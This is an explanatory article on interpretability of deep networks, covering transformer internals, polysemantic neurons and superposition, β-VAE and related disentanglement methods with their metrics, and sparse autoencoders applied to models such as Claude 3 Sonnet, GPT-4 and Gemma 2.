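# Explaining deep networks from the inside: disentangled features, attention and unsupervised analysis, and how they are checked

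## What there is to inspect inside a network

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that runs its input through a sequence of many simple steps, called layers. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern each layer, by adjusting them over many examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and every intermediate number it computes between input and output, but none of these numbers is labeled. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain these computations in terms a person can follow. One branch, called mechanistic or inner interpretability, studies the intermediate numbers.

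A layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each output number is computed by one neuron, which multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer's activation is its whole output list for one input. A layer of 512 neurons has an activation of 512 numbers, and it helps to picture this as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, because many methods look for meaningful directions there.

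Some neurons are easy to describe. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found neurons in an early layer that respond to curves at a particular angle, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to dog heads in any pose. By following the weights, they could also trace how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog head.

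Input attribution relates a network's output to its input instead of explaining its internal parts. A saliency map, for instance, uses the gradient of the score for "dog" to mark the pixels to which that score is most sensitive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that such a map shows which pixels matter, but not how the network represents them or what it does with them across its layers. The distinction is slightly blurred because the same gradient calculation also works on activations. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by what a method explains, covering methods that explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations and excluding those that trace outputs to inputs.

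Researchers look inside networks because two networks can give the same outputs by quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. The computation can also be one that nobody would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. A person might add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

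### Inside a transformer

Most current work studies transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation and that now underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. (Versions for images cut the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token.) From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. After L layers the stream at one position is

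h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L)

where h_0 is the starting vector, and A_k and M_k are the vectors that the attention part and the MLP of layer k added. A final matrix turns h_L into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's prediction of the next token comes from those scores.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this sum. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets later layers use what earlier layers put there. Researchers can also use the sum to examine how much each term contributed to an output. But each term depends on the earlier ones, so removing one also changes those after it. The formula also omits a normalisation step, which rescales the stream before it enters each part.

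The MLP is an ordinary pair of layers that works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the MLP's input x has 512 numbers, its middle layer has 2,048, and its output has 512. A transformer's "neurons" are usually the units in this middle layer. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one token to another.

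An attention part consists of several heads that work side by side. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries of all positions as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, and write d for the length of a query. The head then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

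In the attention formula softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps these products from getting too large. If the d entries of a query and of a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region of extremely small gradients, which would slow training. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by the total for its row, so every row becomes a set of attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. Multiplying by V gives, for each position, the average of the value vectors under those weights.

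Suppose d is 4, and a query has dot products 4 and 0 with the keys of two tokens. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, whose exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, and normalizing these gives attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds 0.88 times the first value vector to 0.12 times the second, and a final matrix maps the result back to full width before it is added to the residual stream. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

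The original transformer ran eight heads in each attention layer, with queries of length 64. Elhage and colleagues showed that the outputs of the heads add together, so researchers can study one head at a time. They also showed that a head separates into a part that sets where it attends (the QK circuit) and a part that sets what it copies from there (the OV circuit). Because heads add material from other positions, the stream at a position no longer describes only the token there after the first layer.

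### From neurons to features

Labelling neurons one by one works for the curve detectors of InceptionV1 but fails for many of their neighbours. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in that network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two odder examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50: one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

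*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models also, and found that it is hard to capture their several meanings in an explanation written in a single pass. Attention heads are no better as units, according to Sharkey and colleagues, because they can be polysemantic too. Polysemanticity causes even more difficulty when following a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

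A network doesn't have to represent each property with its own neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent "cat" by the activation (0.6, 0.8) and "car" by (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is active for both, so it is polysemantic, but the two properties remain perfectly separate because their activation vectors are perpendicular. The dot product of the activation with (0.6, 0.8) detects cats, giving 1 for the cat and 0 for the car. The next layer can easily do this, since neurons compute dot products.

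A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, as "cat" does here. There is a further reason to think in directions for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. In the middle layer of an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, but polysemantic neurons occur there too. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular.

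How far the assumption holds is still open. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Even a direction that works may not capture everything the model represents about a concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has identified.

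### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. It can easily be one without the other. A standard way to label a direction is to collect the inputs that score highest on it and ask people what those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in 2021 for directions in BERT, a language model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Each label could fit the examples the annotator saw, but the network was the same throughout, so the labels cannot all fully describe what the direction does.

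In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) extends the warning to attention maps and written rationales, which may seem right without matching the computation. Zhao also notes that a huge graph that software has extracted from a network may be faithful but unreadable.

To find out whether a network uses what an explanation names, researchers change the activation and watch the output.

- Ablation removes an internal component, for instance by setting its value to zero or to its average, to see what the network can no longer do.
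- Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input, to see whether the output follows.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation, to push the network's behaviour towards the property in question.

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "the capital of France is", and a researcher replaces the activation at one site with the activation the model computed there for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that site carries information about the country. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

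### Kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

Researchers check explanations of a network's internals in five ways, one of which is intervention. The order below is rough. A theorem may not apply to a network that breaks its assumptions, whereas an intervention is always made on the network being explained.

1. A score puts a number on the fit, such as the share of the variation in activations that the explanation leaves unaccounted for. A bad score rules out an explanation that does not even match the data. A good score rules out very little, because it does not show how well a meaningless explanation would have done.

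2. A comparison with known answers or random controls supplies that missing yardstick. Researchers try the method on a network whose workings they know, because they compiled a simple program into its weights, or they repeat the measurement on random directions or on randomly chosen components in equal number. This can rule out that a good result comes from the method or the data and owes nothing to what the network learned. Sharkey and colleagues give reason to worry about that. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2014 that arbitrarily chosen directions often get plausible explanations too, and Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some gradient-based attributions do not depend on the model at all.

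3. An intervention can rule out a bystander, meaning a component that varies along with a behaviour and contributes nothing to it. If a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, Räuker and colleagues reason, then ablating it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. A null result is harder to read, since another component may compensate. The edited activation may also be unlike any that the network meets in ordinary use, and the finding covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

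4. A uniqueness theorem can rule out rival explanations that fit equally well. It proves that, under stated assumptions, the data allow only one set of features, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Everything then hangs on the assumptions. When two features always occur together in the data, as Zhao points out, a method that merely learns to rebuild activations cannot reliably separate them without assuming something more.

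5. A proof over all inputs in a region can rule out every counterexample there, including those that no test set would contain. The region might be all images within a small distance of one photograph, and programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A proof of this kind is silent about inputs outside the region, and it settles only the property that somebody managed to write down in mathematical form.

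## Training networks to keep factors of variation apart

One response to polysemantic neurons is to train a network whose individual coordinates have separate meanings from the start. Suppose the images in a dataset differ in only a few underlying properties, called factors of variation, such as an object's shape, size and position. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate corresponds to one factor, so if the object grows, one number changes and the rest stay roughly the same.

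Researchers wanted networks to learn to separate factors of variation from images alone, without labels. Labels are costly, and Kim and Mnih (2018) add in *Disentangling by Factorising* that labels may leave out factors that people find hard to identify. A standard test case is dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. A program generated the images, so researchers know the true factors and can compare them with what the network learns.

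### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

Most of this work builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced as a way to generate images. It is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into an image. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training minimises

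loss = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction error is large when the decoder's image differs from the original image x. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of latents that the encoder outputs for x. The prior p(z) is fixed, and under it each latent independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z), and for a single latent it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a divergence of 0 and carries no information. Setting μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 gives the decoder a fairly precise number but raises the divergence to about 3.8. Training therefore favours using a latent only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the second term.

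Plain VAEs separate factors to some extent on simple data. They do so poorly on harder datasets, such as CelebA's celebrity photographs or renderings of 3D chairs, according to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022).

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the VAE only by multiplying its KL term by a number β greater than 1. They gave two reasons why this should help. A larger penalty on information makes the network encode the images more efficiently, and if independent factors generated the images, an efficient code should follow those factors. The prior also treats the latents as independent, so penalizing departures from it more heavily should make the latents more independent. On images of chairs, a plain VAE mixed a chair's width with its leg style and the viewing angle, while β-VAE had a separate latent for each.

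A higher β makes the images blurrier, because the latents carry less detail. The best β also depends on the data. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for CelebA. They could not calculate the best value directly, so they suggested choosing it with some labelled data or by looking at the results, which adds a little human supervision to an unsupervised method.

### Total correlation

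In 2018 two groups worked out which part of the KL term was doing the useful work. Write q(z) for the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, and q(z_j) for the distribution of latent j by itself. The ratio inside the KL term is then a product of three ratios:

q(z|x) / p(z) = [q(z|x) / q(z)] × [q(z) / ∏ q(z_j)] × [∏ q(z_j) / ∏ p(z_j)]

Taking logarithms and averaging over the dataset turns the product into a sum, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) showed in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*:

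average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

The first term is the mutual information between images and latents, which measures how much the latents reveal about which image went in. The last term measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the standard bell curve. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latents are independent across the dataset. For example, if two latents are each 0 or 1 equally often and always match, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability ½, compared with ¼ if the latents were independent, so the total correlation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

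β-VAE raises the price of all three terms, including the mutual information that the decoder needs for a sharp image. FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, and β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, put extra weight on the total correlation alone. The difficulty is in estimating it, since q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. Kim and Mnih take a batch of latent vectors and shuffle the values of each latent separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between latents. They then train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish shuffled vectors from real ones, and compute the total correlation from its output. Chen and colleagues use a weighted formula on each batch and need no second network.

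In dSprites the factors vary independently, because every size occurs at every position. If one latent tracked position and another tracked a mixture of position and size, the two would be correlated and the loss would be higher. Giving each latent its own factor avoids this penalty, but so do some arrangements that mix the factors. For example, if two latents follow independent standard bell curves, rotating them by 45 degrees yields two new latents that are just as independent, but each mixes both factors. The same problem provably affects every unsupervised method that makes no further assumptions about the model and the data. VAEs often do better than this suggests, probably because the encoder's noise is separate for each latent, which favours particular axes much as principal component analysis does (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging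 Domain*).

In early experiments on dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's own score, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.73 for β-VAE at similar reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation were usually more disentangled, though many individual runs still did badly. Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation isn't enough, because an encoder that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero. The penalty also applies to the encoder's random draws, while researchers normally use the means as the representation. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found that for β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of the draws but substantially increased that of the means.

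### Traversing a latent

The most direct way to see what a latent does is a traversal. For example, a researcher encodes a dSprites image of a heart and notes the mean of each latent. The researcher then sets one latent to each whole number from −3 to 3, keeps the others at their means, and decodes each version. If that latent tracks horizontal position, the seven images show the same heart at seven places from one side to the other. If the heart also grows or turns, the latent is entangled.

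Kim and Mnih's best β-VAE and FactorVAE models both had latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size. Neither handled shape reliably, partly because shape comes in three separate kinds while the latents vary continuously. Orientation was also difficult because angles lie on a circle, and a single latent on a line has to break that circle somewhere. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, saw a similar effect with the viewing angle of a teapot, which their models spread over several latents that looked like sines and cosines.

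A traversal is an intervention because the researcher sets the latent by hand. But a person has to judge the pictures, so comparing hundreds of training runs this way is hardly practical.

### Scoring a representation

Higgins and colleagues proposed measuring disentanglement by holding one factor fixed, varying the rest, and training a simple classifier to identify the fixed factor from the latents. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100 percent on this test, with shape excluded from the factors, even though its latents did not encode orientation at all. The classifier had learned to output "orientation" whenever all the other factors had changed.

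Two later measures, both from 2018, start from a table of how strongly each latent relates to each factor. Chen and colleagues fill theirs with mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. For each factor, their mutual information gap (MIG) subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides the result by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the factor. The score is the average over factors.

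In a made-up example, position has 16 equally likely values (4 bits), size has 4 (2 bits), and the two are independent. Latent 1 carries three of the position bits, and latent 2 carries the fourth and both size bits.

| | Position (4 bits) | Size (2 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gap for position is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the gap for size is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, so the MIG is 0.75.

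Eastwood and Williams train a regressor to predict each factor from the latents and record how important each latent is to the prediction. From this they compute three scores, together known as DCI. Suppose the importances are proportional to the bits, so that they are 0.75 and 0.25 for position, and 0 and 1 for size.

- Disentanglement looks along each row and is high when a latent matters to only one factor. Each latent scores 1 minus the entropy of its row, after scaling the row to sum to one and taking logarithms to the base of the number of factors. Latent 1 scores 1. Latent 2 has shares of 0.2 and 0.8, whose entropy is 0.72, so it scores 0.28. Latent 1 holds 0.375 of the total importance and latent 2 holds 0.625, so the weighted average is about 0.55.
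- Completeness looks down each column and is high when one latent captures the whole of a factor. Here the base of the logarithm is the number of latents. Position scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and size scores 1, for an average of about 0.59.
- Informativeness is the error of the prediction itself. The two latents together determine both factors exactly, so a flexible enough regressor would make no error at all.

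The same representation therefore scores 0.75, 0.55, 0.59 and a perfect mark. The measures can differ far more than that. If latent 1 held both factors entirely and latent 2 were empty, the MIG and completeness would both be 1, and disentanglement would be 0. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that MIG measures compactness, meaning whether each factor is captured by a single latent. The disentanglement score instead measures whether each latent captures a single factor.

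Locatello and colleagues compared the measures on trained models and found that most of them correlated strongly on dSprites but only mildly on more complex data. They show two models of Shapes3D, a set of rendered rooms with one object in each, whose traversals look about equally good. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and the second only 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement scores are in the opposite order, at 0.77 and 0.94. The choice of regressor also affects the score. In Eastwood and Williams's teapot experiment, the plain VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 and β-VAE 0.66 with a linear regressor, but the same latents scored 0.86 and 0.90 with a random forest. A single score therefore depends on a particular definition of disentanglement, and small differences between methods don't mean much.

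### Realistic data

The scores all need the true factors, which nobody has for ordinary photographs, so the early papers could show only traversals for CelebA. Some were striking, and Chen and colleagues counted 15 attributes that β-TCVAE had found without labels, including baldness and face width. These traversals are now mainly of historical interest, because a good traversal from one run is little evidence of how often the method works.

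Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 still relies on drawn or rendered images. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) compares its method with others on dSprites and Shapes3D. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the VAE with a newer kind of image generator and tests it on Shapes3D, rendered cars and a simulated robot arm. It shows that swapping one factor between two images, for instance giving one room the wall colour of another, leaves the other attributes unchanged. The measures of 2018 also remain in use, for example in *Decafs* (2026). *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) assumes that the target factors are known in advance, as it says most earlier work does. It also describes a gap between methods that have theoretical guarantees but work only on simple datasets and methods that perform well without any guarantee.

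Some recent work aims for a coarser separation that is useful on scientific data. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) separates what is common to all conditions from what is specific to one condition, such as a medical treatment or a species. The result is two blocks of latents, and a single latent within a block need not be interpretable on its own.

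Real factors also tend to depend on one another. When Chen and colleagues trained on synthetic faces with some poses over-represented, they were less likely to get a disentangled model. It may also be unclear what the factors are. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Physical laws let only two of the four vary freely, so a network would be correct whether it represented all four or only temperature and current.

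### Building an interpretable network and explaining an existing one

A β-VAE is a new network with a readable middle layer, so it doesn't explain an image classifier or language model that has already been trained. Its own encoder and decoder are as opaque as any other deep network. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) studies VAEs by intervening on their internal parts. It also finds that on dSprites, β-VAE has the highest disentanglement score, though only 0.305, and a plain VAE is close behind it on informativeness. The β-VAE's extra penalty seems mainly to rearrange information that the plain VAE already had.

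This research gave people explaining existing networks a clear target and ways to score representations against known factors. However, these scores can mislead when researchers apply them to large pretrained models. Joshi and colleagues tested several measures on pure random noise instead of a representation. On the mean correlation coefficient, a popular measure that pairs each factor with its best-matching coordinate, the noise scored 0.83 out of 1 when there were half as many coordinates as samples, because with so many coordinates some match each factor by chance. A language model with 4,096 coordinates, tested on a few hundred samples, is well within the range where this happens, so Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation next to the real one.

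Autoencoders are also used to analyse existing networks. Sparse autoencoders take a network's activations as input and penalise the number of active latents, whereas β-VAE penalises the information in its latents.

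## Separating features in a trained network with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many more latents than there are numbers in the activations it encodes, whereas a VAE has far fewer latents than its images have pixels. An SAE needs the extra latents because of superposition. If a layer of 768 numbers stores several thousand features, a method that returns at most 768 directions, such as principal component analysis, cannot give each feature its own direction.

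### Superposition

A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n, which makes superposition possible. Superposition causes interference, because a neuron that detects one feature also responds partly to any other active feature whose direction overlaps with the first feature's direction.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to see when storing more features than dimensions is worth the interference. One network had to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then rebuild all five with a ReLU. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs,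 with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features are rarely active together, so they rarely interfere, and the ReLU can filter out some of the interference that remains.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single pair of independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first minus the second as one number. The ReLU of that number gives the first feature, and the ReLU of its negative gives the second. Both answers are right unless both features are active, which at p = 0.05 happens on one input in 400. A linear readout accounts for at most half the variance of either feature, however small p is. So a feature may be present even if a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a property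 from activations) predicts it badly.

Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this would apply to real networks. Finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to answer the question, because perpendicular directions can produce them too, as in the earlier cat and car example.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued that superposition did not cause the polysemanticity seen in the early networks that researchers had studied. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that it detects pointed objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI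 tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. The estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is about 90 percent, though thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 90 and 1.7 percent figures are not directly comparable.

Even if each neuron had one main meaning, the network could still use superposition, because a neuron's weaker responses could carry parts of other features. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers have to find its meaningful directions some other way.

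### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first step is to collect activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) takes them from a classifier that identifies aircraft in photographs. The classifier's last feature stage outputs 768 numbers for each of 49 patches of an image, so each photograph supplies 49 activations. The classifier's weights stay fixed from then on.

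An encoder turns each activation x into a longer list of latents z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Sharma's SAE had 8,192 latents. Each one works like an ordinary ReLU neuron, with its own row of W_enc as its weights. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the first column of W_dec, the direction that belongs to latent 1. These columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

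loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of all the latents. With 8,192 latents and 768 numbers to rebuild, the SAE can get a small error in endless ways, most of which use many latents at once. The penalty favours those that use few. Researchers usually fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making every latent smaller and every direction longer, without using fewer latents.

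Sharma's SAE explained 99.78 percent of the variance of activations from test images. Some of its latents respond to fuselage windows on airliners or to the struts between a biplane's wings. Others are less clear-cut. One responds only on Boeing 737s, mostly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the region around an engine. An almost perfect reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that every latent had a single meaning.

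### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features along directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these three directions have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose an SAE's dictionary already holds all three and its encoder uses the same directions, an arrangement called tied weights. With no constants, z is the ReLU of the three dot products with x.

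If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the activation is d₁ and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, giving z = (1, 0, 0), so the SAE recovers the feature exactly.

If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE identifies the right two features but gives both at half strength because of interference: each feature adds 1 to its own latent and subtracts 0.5 from the other's. The rebuilt activation is half of the original, so the squared error is 0.25. If all three features are active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

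Giving the encoder its own weights would not solve the problem. To be right every time, latent 1 would have to equal 1 for feature 1 alone, for features 1 and 2, and for features 1 and 3. These inputs are three points in the plane that do not lie on a line, so the only linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at all three is the constant 1, which would keep the latent on even when feature 1 was absent. A slower procedure that searched for the non-negative combination with the smallest total would recover both features at full strength. SAE researchers have still argued for the simple encoder, because a feature that only an iterative search can extract may be useless to the network's next layer. According to Shi and colleagues, that argument has not yet been tested empirically.

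The L1 penalty also makes latents too small even without interference. Suppose feature 1 is again active alone, with λ = 0.2. Exact recovery has no error and a penalty of 0.2. If a constant of −0.1 in the encoder lowers the latent to 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Training therefore settles on a value below the true one, an effect called shrinkage.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

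Shrinkage happens because the L1 penalty depends on how large a latent is as well as on whether it is active. One early fix, the gated SAE, uses one path to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine its size, and penalises only the first. At many sites in the network, it needed about half as many active latents for the same reconstruction accuracy. Most of this gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. In a blind comparison, people found its latents about as interpretable as those of a standard SAE.

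TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. This gives researchers direct control over sparsity. But inputs differ in how much they contain, and a fixed k gives a comma as many latents as a word full of meaning. BatchTopK sets the average instead, by keeping the largest values across a whole batch. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, which it learns in training:

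JumpReLU(t) = t if t > θ, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose an SAE has four latents. Their values before selection are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 on one input, and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on another.

| Rule | Kept for the first input | Kept for the second input |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

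Like BatchTopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but it compares each latent with its own threshold, independently of the other latents and the rest of the batch. It is usually trained with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents regardless of their size, so a latent at 5 adds the same penalty as one at 2. Because this count changes in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

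Large SAEs can also have many dead latents, which stop activating and so stop learning. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents in OpenAI's widest SAEs died. To reduce this, OpenAI's researchers initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and trained the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both changes, only 7 percent of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million.

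### Labelling the latents

Nobody can read through examples for millions of latents, so researchers use language models to do it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A language model is given some passages on which a latent is active and some on which it is not, and writes a short explanation of the difference, perhaps "mentions of bridges". A model then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of passages and picks out those on which it expects the latent to be active. The explanation scores higher when these choices are more accurate. Explanations of latents that are active less often tend to score slightly higher.

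A good score means that the label predicts when the latent is active. The score doesn't measure the latent's effect on the output, which can differ from what the label suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Few latents had a consistent effect across contexts.

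A latent's effect on a model's output often can't be described by a single direction. This is clearest in a copying task, where the prompt contains a string of random words and a target word, then the string again, and the model has to produce the target. A latent that helps with the copying supports a different word in each prompt, so its effect has no fixed direction. Latents connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these also usually spread over several directions. Anyone who wants to steer a model with a latent therefore has to measure its effect rather than rely on its label.

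### What researchers found at scale

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One of the SAE's latents represented "God". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses this example to explain both the early excitement about SAEs and the later disappointment. Closer inspection may show that such a latent also activates on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

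In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *OpenAI, Anthropic Research Reveals More About How LLMs Affect Security and Bias* (Crouse, 2024) describes one latent that was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and some latents that responded to the same concept in several languages. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live.

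OpenAI followed two weeks later with its 16 million latents for GPT-4, including some for human flaws, price increases and algebraic rings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*, many others were hard to understand or active on text unrelated to the concept they seemed to represent. OpenAI thought covering everything in GPT-4 might take billions or trillions of latents.

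Outsiders could not examine either of those models. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, an openly available family of models. The SAEs cover every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Producing them took more than 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3.

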